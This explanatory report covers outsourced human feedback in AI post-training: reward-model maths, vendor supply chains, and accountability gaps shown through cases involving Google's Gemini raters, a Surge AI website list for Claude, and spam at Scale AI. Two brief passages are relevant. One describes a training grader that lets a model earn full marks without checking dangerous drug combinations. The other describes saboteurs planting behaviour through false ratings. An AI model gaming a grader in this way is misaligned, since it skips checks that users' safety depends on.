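# Outsourced AI post-training: who answers when a vendor's human feedback fails

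## How AI developers buy human feedback

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns grammar and facts by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, but it learns little about what a person asking a question wants. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Much of this second stage depends on people, who compare the model's answers, correct them and write better ones.

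AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They buy much of their human feedback from vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which find the people, assign the tasks and send back the results. These people may be called annotators, AI trainers, data workers or experts. This report calls them all "raters", whatever their employment status.

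A single piece of feedback may therefore pass through three or four organisations before it changes a model. If it is wrong, or someone tampers with it, leaks it or collects it without the right to do so, each organisation can blame another. Who answers for the failure depends on contracts, the law and how the feedback passes between organisations.

### One rating, from prompt to model

In a policy on personal data in training, Anthropic outlines how human feedback works. The model writes several responses to one prompt, human reviewers judge them for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and the developer uses those judgments to steer the model towards better answers.

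A preference rating is a rater's choice between two answers a model has written to the same prompt. For example, the prompt might be "My father takes warfarin. Can he have ibuprofen for a sore knee?" Answer A calls an ordinary dose harmless. Answer B warns that combining ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests asking a pharmacist for an alternative. The rater reads both, consults the instructions and picks one.

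No developer can have a person judge every answer a model writes during training. So it trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would pick. The reward model gives each answer a score, s, and a standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(rater picks B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater picks B is 50%. It rises to 73% if B leads by one point and 88% if B leads by two. After each rating, the training procedure shifts the scores to make the rater's actual choice more likely, and it shifts them further when the choice was less expected. If B leads by one point, a rater who picks B moves the scores in proportion to 0.27. A tired rater who picks A moves them in proportion to 0.73, which is nearly three times as far and in the wrong direction.

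Over many ratings of similar pairs, the scores settle where the predicted share of raters preferring each answer matches the actual share. If one rater in four wrongly prefers A, B still finishes about 1.1 points ahead, and the model still learns to prefer B, but less strongly. If six in ten prefer A, perhaps because the instructions praised short and reassuring answers, A, the dangerous answer, scores higher.

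Scattered mistakes by raters do far less damage than shared ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing ratings, argues that the way vendors organise the work can produce shared mistakes. Raters on one project may live in the same region and work under the same policies, software and schedules, so they can make the same errors, and adding more raters of the same kind won't cancel them.

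In the last step, the developer uses the reward model to train the main model. The main model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Nobody can then find the warfarin rating by inspecting the finished model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty across AI supply chains generally. A bad output often can't be traced to its source because different inputs can produce the same output. Ratings are also only one of several influences on a model. Anthropic, for example, also trains its models on written principles.

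What counts as a wrong rating depends on the job the rater's judgment is meant to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three such jobs: extending the developer's own judgment to more cases than its staff could handle, providing evidence, and carrying an authority of its own. In the warfarin case, a pharmacist's rating is evidence about a medical fact and can be plainly mistaken. A rating of how warmly a chatbot should speak may just extend the developer's taste, in which case a rater errs by misreading the instructions. If a developer asks a cross-section of the public how a model should treat a disputed political question, it can hardly call the majority's answer an error because it dislikes it. A developer that hasn't decided which job it is paying for will struggle to show that a vendor did it badly.

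### Written answers, rubrics and training environments

Preference ratings are the best-known product, but vendors sell others. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile written for investors, describes the industry moving from fixed datasets towards written answers, preference ratings and simulated tasks for AI agents.

For some feedback, a doctor or lawyer writes the answer the model should have given, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article drawing on Fast Company's reporting, Mercor's experts also write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, then correct its answers. Such problems are getting harder to write. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems expecting them to defeat every model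 for two years, but has watched ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. A rubric for the warfarin question might award five points for naming the bleeding risk and three for sending the user to a pharmacist, and deduct five for recommending a dose. A person or another model then marks each answer against the list. If the expert who writes the rubric leaves out the bleeding risk, that one mistake affects the mark of every answer graded against it.

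To make a training environment, a vendor builds a simulated workplace, such as a pharmacy's ordering system, gives the model a task in it and supplies an automatic grader that checks the result. If the grader checks only that an order went through, a model can earn full marks without checking for dangerous drug combinations. The vendor's programmer has then set the standard of conduct, perhaps without noticing. Demand for these environments has drawn in the big vendors. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor has bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them and that Mercor's chief executive had backed.

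The vendor micro1 can sell the same ready-made data to several customers, at gross margins of 80–90%, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia. A flaw in such a dataset could reach competing models at once, and no single buyer would be well placed to notice that the others had the same problem.

### From developer to rater

The supply chain nominally has four links (developer, vendor, recruiter and rater), but firms combine or multiply them. Mercor, for example, does its own recruiting. Scale AI reaches many raters through a platform called Outlier, and Surge AI does so through one called DataAnnotation, so raters may know the platform better than the company behind it. The chain can also be longer. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) traces work through African centres that serve mainly as offshore suppliers to North American and European outsourcing companies,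 which in turn serve Western technology firms. The industry's secrecy made even these basic relationships hard to trace.

Each company in the supply chain has different information. The developer knows which model the feedback will train and can test the model afterwards, but can't directly see how a rating was produced. The vendor can see this, or could, because it runs the platform and keeps the records of pay and hours, but it normally can't see how the ratings affect the model. A separate recruiter knows a candidate's credentials but perhaps little about the task.

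Raters see the prompt, the answers and the instructions, but often don't know who the client is. Job postings typically don't name the developer, and workers must sign non-disclosure agreements, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. A rater who spots a dangerous instruction may therefore not know which developer to tell, and the contract may forbid telling anyone except the vendor.

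Reporting a problem to the vendor doesn't always work either. The news site Bianet interviewed a communications expert, under the name Victoria, whom a vendor had hired for a leading developer's project. Victoria said the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, raters were no longer paid for work that ran over the limit, and the workforce tripled. On the project's message channel, team leads rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and some had posted notices telling raters not to message them. This is one anonymous person's account of one project. Still, the client made the decision that mattered most for quality, how long a rater could spend on an answer, and the people who could see its effects had no way to tell the client about them.

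*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* lists details that public sources rarely disclose, including how vendors route tasks between projects and whether the people who label disturbing material also do preference ratings.

### The market in 2026

More figures are public for Mercor than for any other vendor. It took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other products build on), according to Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. By the summer its annualized revenue was $2 billion. Gross revenue overstates what Mercor keeps, because contractors receive 60–70% of what it bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg. In November the company raised $750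 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

Mercor's rivals are large too. According to Inc. Russia, Handshake, which began as a hiring platform, has annualized gross revenue above $1 billion, and micro1 has $500 million. Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue without venture capital and supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Dagens PS. Scale AI was valued at more than $29 billion in 2025, when Meta invested in it. Estimates of the whole market lag behind this growth. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiter's guide, repeats one estimate of $3.77 billion for all data collection and labelling in 2024, while Mercor, Handshake and micro1 alone now have annualized billings of about $3.5 billion.

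Vendors may have few staff to supervise each rater. Mercor has around 400 full-time staff and, by its chief executive's count, more than 100,000 experts in its network, though they don't all work at once. Surge AI counts its raters in the hundreds of thousands, while Contrary Research's profile puts the number at more than a million, which suggests that the industry defines its workforce loosely.

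Pay for expert feedback varies widely between vendors. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that on December 4, 2026, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, while Volga Partners advertised $24. The category is broad, and some of that gap must reflect different jobs. But a developer can't assume that "expert feedback" from two vendors comes from comparable experts.

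### Why developers buy instead of hiring

The usual business reason for outsourcing human feedback is specialisation. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) explain AI supply chains in general by the fact that firms that do one thing develop methods suited to it and do it more cheaply. A developer may need eighty cardiologists in March and none in April, and a vendor can move them to another client. Expert raters are also scarce. Mercor's chief executive told Fast Company that demand is three to four times what the company can supply.

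*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that outsourcing also lets AI producers benefit from data workers' output without any responsibility to manage them, supervise them or set their wages. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes labelling contracts as a form of regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves work abroad and uses another country's weaker labour or privacy law to cut its costs and legal risk.

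Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, because a developer that wants only flexibility would sign much the same contract as one that wants only distance. Developers also outsource to different degrees. OpenAI is building a large in-house team for human data while still buying from Surge, Mercor and Handshake, according to *Who Leads the Human Data Market?*, a comparison published by Careerflow, which has its own interest in the market.

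### Accountability, liability and oversight

Accountability, liability and oversight have different meanings, though people often use the words interchangeably. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Cobbe and colleagues treat it as an arrangement between an actor, who gives the account, and a forum, such as a regulator, which weighs it and may impose a penalty or demand changes. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. Oversight is the practical ability to see what is happening and correct it.

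In the warfarin example, suppose most raters chose answer A, the model learned to reassure, and a user's father took the ibuprofen and was hospitalized. If a court orders the developer to pay, the developer is liable, even though it may have had no oversight of the raters and no way to learn why they chose A. A team lead at the vendor did have oversight, through a dashboard showing that raters spent forty seconds on questions that needed five minutes. That team lead owes the family nothing and may never have to explain the ratings to anyone. The vendor is accountable to the developer, which can demand an explanation and cancel the contract, but not to the patient, who has never heard of it. The developer compensates the family, but raters on the next project still rush their ratings.

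### How far each company can see

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can't see. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but it may know nothing past those one or two steps. For a developer, the first step is the vendor and the second may be a recruiter or an offshore contractor, so the rater can be beyond the developer's horizon. The rater, in turn, may know only the platform that pays them.

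Their paper deals mostly with the other end of the trade, where businesses build products on AI services rented from large cloud companies and know little about how those services work. It discusses labelling only briefly. The idea of a horizon also applies to post-training, but the buyer can have more bargaining power. A small business renting a model from Google usually has to accept Google's terms, whereas a developer that provides a large share of a vendor's revenue can bargain, and could ask for records of who rated what. Such a developer partly chooses its own horizon when it negotiates the contract.

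Distance also changes how people think about their duties. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged possible harms but almost always thought that someone else in the supply chain should deal with them. One, who worked on machine translation, thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Another compared the work to making machines that make pipe, which somebody else might turn into gun barrels. Ethics work that didn't fit neatly into anyone's task often went undone or went to contractors.

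One engineer in the study, whose team had been asked to track the movements of garment workers, did watch the videos that the client had sent as training data. They showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and she realised that the system would record their rests as idleness. The team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person to inspect the footage. They interviewed only a few people, mostly engineers, so the study can't show how staff at data vendors think. But when a developer outsources feedback, this close inspection of raw material happens outside the company.

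In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) trace what they call "accountability fragmentation" to three causes. Companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when two companies' work is combined. All three fit the warfarin case, where hurried ratings and instructions that favoured brevity might each have been tolerable alone. But the chain that Reed and colleagues describe begins with the developer and leaves out vendors and raters. A regulator who adopted their scheme could therefore end up asking developers for knowledge that their vendors hold.

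Cen and colleagues' map of the AI industry includes human annotators at its upstream end. It covers about 9,700 organisations and other actors and draws on more than 13,000 public documents. Its coverage of the trade in human feedback is incomplete because public documents omit private deals.

Researchers disagree about how much of this fragmentation can be fixed. *No One to Blame* (2026) presents nine categories of conditions under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved, and its themes include gaps between organisations, including those that outsourcing creates. Reed and colleagues are more hopeful. They would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible and add duties for others according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Hopkins and colleagues point out that people design these supply chains and could design them differently. The hopeful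 view looks stronger for human feedback, because the supply chain is short, every link in it rests on an agreement, and a platform that pays by the task has to record who did each task. The records may well exist, but who has the right to see them is an open question that depends on contract terms and the law.

### Four kinds of failure

Poor quality is the most common worry. Raters may be careless, unqualified or short of time, which suggests the vendor is at fault. They may also follow bad instructions perfectly, in which case the fault began with the developer. The data can look the same in both cases, and buyers can't always tell them apart with their quality checks.

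Tampering is deliberate. A rater might paste in a chatbot's answers to earn more per hour, or someone might submit false ratings to plant a particular behaviour in the model. The formula for the reward model gives extra weight to surprising choices, so saboteurs can have some effect even when honest raters outnumber them. Vendors are best placed to detect tampering, but they have a commercial reason not to look for it in work they have already billed.

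A leak at a vendor can expose many people who never signed anything with it. The developer's instructions and unreleased plans pass through the vendor's systems, and so do the raters' identity documents and recorded interviews. Raters also sometimes read material from the developer's users, who may not know that a stranger is reading it.

Feedback produced with unlawful inputs may be excellent. A rater may have copied a protected text into a model answer, a developer may have passed on private conversations without a legal basis, or a vendor may have broken employment law to deliver the work at the agreed price. Tests of the model's behaviour will not reveal any of this, since the resulting feedback may have improved the model.

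## Who writes the rating instructions: Google's raters and a list of websites for Claude

Raters follow written guidelines for judging answers. If a guideline is wrong, careful raters do more harm than careless ones because they apply it consistently. Either the developer or the vendor may write the guidelines. Google reportedly wrote a disputed rule for people rating its chatbot Gemini. The vendor Surge AI reportedly drew up a list of websites for people training Claude, and Anthropic said it had no knowledge of the list.

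### Three minutes to check an answer

In January 2023, as Google hurried to catch up with ChatGPT, its contractors began receiving AI tasks. Thousands of them, employed by vendors including Appen and Accenture, worked on Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. Some earned as little as $14 an hour. *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) drew on interviews with raters and on internal documents, which showed that raters had as little as three minutes to check an answer. Raters with no relevant training judged answers about medication doses and state laws.

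The guidelines required raters to make sure that answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, but told them to rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search. For judging helpfulness, the guidelines stated, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one worked example, an answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early. The guidelines classed this as a minor error, which is reasonable, since the wrong year matters little to someone asking who Jackson was. Another example concerned the dosage of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, where a misplaced zero could put someone in hospital. A rater with three minutes had to judge whether an error was minor or dangerous.

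Google replied that some of the worried raters may have been judging tone or presentation, not accuracy. The raters had no way to know whether this was true. They told Alba that they had never heard directly from Google about the AI work and didn't know where their feedback went. Their only channel to the company was a comments box on each task.

In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, wrote to Congress that the pace of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". The next month Appen dismissed six raters, citing business conditions. The six filed a complaint alleging retaliation for the letter, and were back in their jobs before the end of June.

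Alba's report leaves open who chose the three-minute deadline. Google said that its suppliers decide their workers' hours and tasks, and that Appen handles all performance reviews. But Google also explained what the ratings were for and why raters used a sliding scale, so it evidently designed at least part of the task.

### The rule against skipping

Google's $83 million contract with Appen for search raters was due to end in March 2024, according to the labour law blog OnLabor (2024). By then Google was also using GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. One of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters" started work in May 2023, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that the company eventually hired as many as 2,000. Most had a master's degree or a doctorate.

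For a while, the guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise" in its subject, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024 Google told GlobalLogic to end this practice, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance. Raters then had to judge the parts of a prompt they understood and add a note that they lacked expertise. They could skip a task only if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One rater objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

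Google didn't dispute the wording. A spokesperson told Engadget that the change needn't affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood, such as the formatting.

That argument works if Google keeps the different judgments apart. A historian can judge whether an answer about warfarin is well organised. But if the form also asks which answer is better overall, the historian is judging the pharmacology too. The note helps only if someone at Google uses it to discard the rating or give it less weight, and Google's statement doesn't explain what happens to the notes.

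Suppose the ratings train a reward model. In this invented example, pharmacists pick the safe warfarin answer nine times in ten, while other raters prefer the reassuring answer and pick the safe one only three times in ten. If pharmacists do all the rating, the reward model scores the safe answer about 2.2 points higher. If they do half of it, the lead shrinks to 0.4 points. If they do less than a third, the dangerous answer scores higher. None of the reporting links the new rule to a particular bad answer from Gemini, but such a rule could produce one this way.

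The old rule had another benefit. A pile of skipped questions about drugs would have told Google that it needed more pharmacists.

### Deadlines, questions and "just ask Gemini"

Time pressure seems to be common among vendors. In 2025 AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company Alphabet, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers at 28 vendors. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater, at the vendor Telus, described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. The survey may not represent the wider workforce, because both organisations campaign for better conditions and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks.

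Respondents also complained about the instructions. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all unusable work. A vendor's quality scores would rarely detect that problem. At GlobalLogic, a rater in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using shared documents that didn't cover the range of answers they had to rate. If "accuracy" there means agreement with the guidelines, a rater could meet the target while applying a bad rule every time.

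When guidelines have gaps, raters can fill them by asking each other, but GlobalLogic made that harder. In January 2025 union members sent colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that within weeks the company restricted its internal social channels and fired Ricardo Levario, a team lead who had circulated the survey. By May GlobalLogic had also forbidden content moderators to ask each other too many questions, while still expecting 97% accuracy, Fraizer reported. Whatever the labour board decides about the firing, raters who can't consult each other have to guess what to do when the guidelines are unclear.

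Andrew Lauzon, another GlobalLogic rater, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that if raters didn't know something, "they just told us to ask Gemini" and finish in five minutes. This defeats the purpose of having a person check. If Gemini wrongly describes a drug combination as safe, a rater who looks it up in Gemini will probably approve the error, and Google will then have a human rating that supports it. Lauzon's quoted remarks don't identify who gave the instruction, so it could have come from Google, GlobalLogic or a team lead.

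The way a developer buys rating work can also create deadlines. A rater at Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, recalled that the man in charge of rating projects for Google told staff at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because "we don't have this project yet". He was apparently trying to win the work. If so, Google may never have set that deadline, but it benefited from vendors competing on speed.

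In August 2025 more than 200 raters on Google's projects, most of them at GlobalLogic, lost their jobs without warning. Lauzon was one of them, and GlobalLogic's only explanation was a "ramp-down" on the project. Some raters blamed the dismissals on their complaints about pay and conditions. Goreja, citing a report in Wired, wrote that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was using raters to train an AI system that could do the rating itself. Such a system would learn from the raters' past judgments, including any errors the guidelines had caused.

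Google said in 2025, much as it had in 2023, that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. It has described those audits in connection with the fair treatment of workers. Such an audit might have caught underpayment, but it would not have caught the rule against skipping, because the auditor would have been inspecting GlobalLogic and the rule was reportedly Google's decision.

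### Are ratings only one signal among many?

Google has twice answered criticism of its guidelines by playing down the effect of ratings. In 2023 it told Alba that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and are far from its only way to promote accuracy. In 2024 it told Engadget that ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work.

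The word "directly" is ambiguous. In standard post-training no rating changes a model's output directly, because it first passes through a reward model. Google may mean only that its ratings take this route, or it may mean that it uses them purely to compare versions of a model. But the 2023 statement also described the ratings as feedback "to improve these models". Even ratings used only for comparison help to choose what users get if Google releases the version of Gemini that raters prefer.

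One of Google's search ranking models, RankEmbed, uses 70 days of search logs and scores from human quality raters, according to testimony by Google's Pandu Nayak in the American antitrust case over search, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land. The example shows that "one signal among several" can still be part of the system. Gemini is a different product, so this doesn't establish how Google uses ratings there.

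The appeal to the aggregate is weaker still, because averaging can't remove a mistake that comes from the guidelines.

Other signals could correct such a mistake if they covered the same kind of question. Google pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which tests whether a model's answer accurately reflects material supplied with the question. But someone who asks about ibuprofen and warfarin usually supplies no material. Separate ratings by doctors would be a much better safeguard, and Google may well have them.

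Google could test its defence by training or evaluating a model twice, once with the ratings from raters who had noted that they lacked expertise and once without those ratings. If the two results matched, the rule would have done little harm. Outsiders can't run that test, and a match would show only that Google had protected itself against its own rule.

### The website list for Claude

In 2025 Business Insider found a spreadsheet, reportedly created by Surge AI, in an open Google Drive folder. It listed websites for gig workers to use or avoid when writing prompts and answers to train Claude. According to the Tom's Guide article *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, more than 120 sites were acceptable, including Harvard University, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. More than 50 were off limits, including the New York Times, the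 Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it did not know about the list, which Surge had reportedly written on its own. Surge quickly took the document offline after hearing of the leak.

Tom's Guide guesses that the banned sites posed licensing or copyright problems, and notes that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over its use of data. This would explain why Reddit and the newspapers were banned. It doesn't easily explain why Bloomberg, which also sells its journalism, was acceptable, or why raters could use Harvard's site but not Stanford's. Someone at Surge may have had a reason for each entry, or someone may have put the list together quickly.

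The choice of sources could affect what Claude learns. Wiley publishes medical journals, so a rater writing about a new treatment might have had to rely on a hospital's summary for patients instead of the study behind it. The list could also have legal consequences. Experts warned that courts may not distinguish sharply between text used to pre-train a model and text used to fine-tune it. If copyright was the reason for the ban, Surge was making decisions about Anthropic's legal exposure without Anthropic's knowledge, by Anthropic's account.

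A vendor has to make some decisions like these. Anthropic wants reviewers to judge accuracy, but someone must still tell raters which sources to trust, and a list of about 170 websites is one way to do that. If there was a fault, it was less that Surge made these decisions than that apparently nobody at Anthropic checked them. Surge was Anthropic's direct supplier, so Anthropic could have asked to see the raters' instructions.

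Another Surge document also got out. Futurism reported that the magazine Inc. had found a set of the company's safety guidelines covering medical advice, hate speech, sexual content and violence. Surge had last updated them in July 2024, but that date doesn't show which projects used them or whether any developer had approved them.

### Approval and version control

Programmers use version control, which records every change to a program along with its author, date and usually a reason. A developer could require the same record for rating guidelines. It could also have a named employee approve each new version before raters see it, and it could attach the version number to every rating.

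In Google's case, such a record would show who stopped raters from skipping prompts, when and why. Google could then pay experts to judge specialist prompts that raters had judged before and after the change, and see whether the raters' agreement with the experts had fallen. The record would also show whether Google or Appen chose the three-minute deadline. Requiring Google's approval would not have prevented the rule against skipping, since Google reportedly wrote it. But a trial might have prevented it, if Google had first given the same few hundred medical questions to doctors and ordinary raters.

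Approval would have done more in the Claude case. Anthropic's staff would have seen the list before raters used it and could have asked about Stanford. Anthropic could not have said afterwards that it didn't know about the list. If a court later ruled against the use of a permitted site, Anthropic could use a version history and a log of each rater's sources to find the affected answers.

Neither measure would capture advice that a team lead gives aloud, such as telling raters to ask Gemini. Approval also takes time, and a team that rewrites its instructions three times in a week probably needs it most but won't want to wait for it.

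Developers also have reason to hesitate because a company that approves every instruction finds it harder to blame the vendor for a bad one. In the United States, control over how contractors work can help make a company their joint employer. Google is contesting that status in court over a group of Accenture writers and analysts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026). Google's statement that its suppliers decide what tasks their workers do is far more useful in that kind of dispute than to a Gemini user who wants to know whether anyone at Google checked the instructions for rating medical answers.

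## Scale AI: failed screening, open documents and a rival as part-owner

Good instructions are of little use if the people following them lack the expertise the developer is paying for. Developers usually leave recruitment and screening to the vendor, so they depend on controls they don't run. Those controls came into question in June 2025 at Scale AI, which was founded in 2016 and was for years the best-known vendor. That month Meta bought nearly half the company, and several of Meta's competitors began to leave.

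Their departure tests the common-sense argument against regulating vendors that a vendor who does bad work will lose its clients. That threat works only if clients notice the bad work and can go elsewhere.

### Spam on the Bulba project

Scale ran a programme called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI, and experts in the relevant fields were supposed to do the work. Blum's *Internal docs* (2025), a report for Inc. magazine, found from Scale's own documents that unqualified contractors had flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", according to Landymore, who summarised the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

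Reviewers can easily spot gibberish, but one who isn't a pharmacist may accept a chatbot's fluent explanation of why a patient can safely combine two drugs. Google would then have paid for an expert's reasoning but trained its model on the output of a competitor's chatbot.

The contractors joined through Outlier and another Scale platform, Remotasks. Clients sometimes required raters to hold particular degrees, but a former Remotasks queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that nobody checked whether they did. The team that assigned contributors once put 800 spammers into the manager's group, where they spammed every task. Scale had too few people to track them all down, so many spammers got paid. Some of the spammers it removed came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

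Scale's fixes were crude. In memos, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. That would exclude a qualified Kenyan chemist but might not stop a spammer in Nairobi who used a VPN to hide their location. Scale also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT. Such tools rely on style, so they can flag a person's own writing and miss a chatbot's. Neither measure could verify that a rater had the required degree, which Scale could have checked with the university.

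Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached a customer. That may be true, since the memos about spammers are evidence that Scale was trying to remove them, and the people who described the chaos were anonymous former workers.

How much spam reached Google depends on how much was submitted and how much of it reviewers caught, and neither figure is public. Suppose 30 of every 100 submissions were spam. If reviewers caught 24 of those, Google received 76 submissions, of which 6, or about 8%, were spam. If they caught 29, the share was 1.4%. Scale's statement is compatible with both outcomes. Spam filtering also doesn't address pharmacology errors made by honest raters who lack the degree.

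### Client files that anyone with the link could read

Also in June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale kept client project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents about work for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI, some marked confidential. They included Google's notes on where Bard fell short. Other files listed raters' private email addresses and named people whom Scale suspected of cheating. Scale's trouble with spam gave it some reason to keep such lists, but no reason to leave them open. Raters have also complained about how closely the company tracks them.

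Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from publicly sharing documents on systems it manages. Business Insider didn't report that anyone hostile had read the files.

Open links are convenient for a vendor with thousands of contractors joining and leaving, because nobody has to manage accounts. Surge AI's list of websites for Claude was also in an open Google Drive folder, so a client that left Scale for Surge might still have had the problem. A client could have found this fault more easily than missing degree checks, because a Google employee with the link to a project's instructions only had to open it in a browser without signing in.

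### Meta's stake and the clients who left

Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab and took about ten employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

Google was Scale's largest client. It spent some $150 million there in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Within days of the news about Meta, Google was talking to Scale's competitors about taking over much of the work. Microsoft was also backing away, and xAI was looking to leave.

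Developers that compete with Meta feared it would learn their research priorities and plans. They often give Scale's raters proprietary data and prototype products to work on. If Google suddenly ordered 5,000 hard problems in tax law, a competitor could guess from the order alone where Gemini was weak and what Google hoped to sell next.

Scale tried to reassure them. In *A Message from Scale’s Interim CEO, Jason Droege*, Droege insisted that the company remained independent and that its commitment to protecting customer data had not changed. Meta's shares carry no voting power, NBC Los Angeles reported in *Scale AI not ‘winding down' following Meta deal*.

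Meta's shares carry no votes, which limits what it can order Scale to do but not what it can find out. Wang had run the company that handled the competitors' projects. When Scale appointed a new chief executive from Google Cloud in July 2026, its press release described Wang as chairman of the board (Scale AI, 2026). None of the reporting shows that a client's secrets reached Meta, but a client couldn't rule this out and could take its next project elsewhere.

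OpenAI gave a different reason for leaving. A spokesperson told Metz, in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, that OpenAI had been winding down its work with Scale before Meta invested, because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. OpenAI also told CNBC that Meta's stake had not influenced the decision. Yet a week earlier its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had indicated that OpenAI meant to keep using Scale. Perhaps OpenAI had been gradually reducing its orders and the deal led it to stop entirely.

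### Quality or ownership

Some evidence suggests that clients had been gradually moving away from Scale over quality. Besides OpenAI's account, three of Reuters' sources said that Google had been trying to spread its work among more vendors for over a year. That effort must have begun by about spring 2024, around the end of the period covered by the Bulba documents. Nobody has reported a connection, and a large buyer may want several suppliers simply to get better prices. Surge had already overtaken Scale by June 2025, according to Palazzolo and Weinberg's *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*.

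Google still planned to increase its spending at Scale by a third in the year after the spam. It decided to pull out of all its key contracts only when Meta invested in Scale. Inc. and Business Insider published their reports after news of the deal, so the reports can't have caused the departures. Google may have known about the spam privately, but if so, it had kept buying from Scale.

The difference probably lies in what a client can observe. Google could read about Meta's stake in the news. To discover that Scale wasn't checking degrees, it would have had to inspect Scale's recruitment records or find enough bad work to become suspicious.

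Suppose a vendor would have to spend $2 million to check the degrees of 20,000 raters, at $100 each, and makes $40 million in profit from one large client. Skipping the checks is profitable unless it raises the chance of losing that client by more than five percentage points. A client that sees only finished work may easily miss that the checks were skipped. Skipping them would be much riskier if the client could inspect the vendor's records at any time.

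Meta's experience is the best evidence that clients eventually react to quality. In late summer 2025, TechCrunch reported that researchers in Meta's new lab thought Scale's data was poor and preferred Surge and Mercor. Meta disputed that the data had quality problems. Ruben Mayer, a former Scale executive whom Meta had hired to oversee data operations, left within two months.

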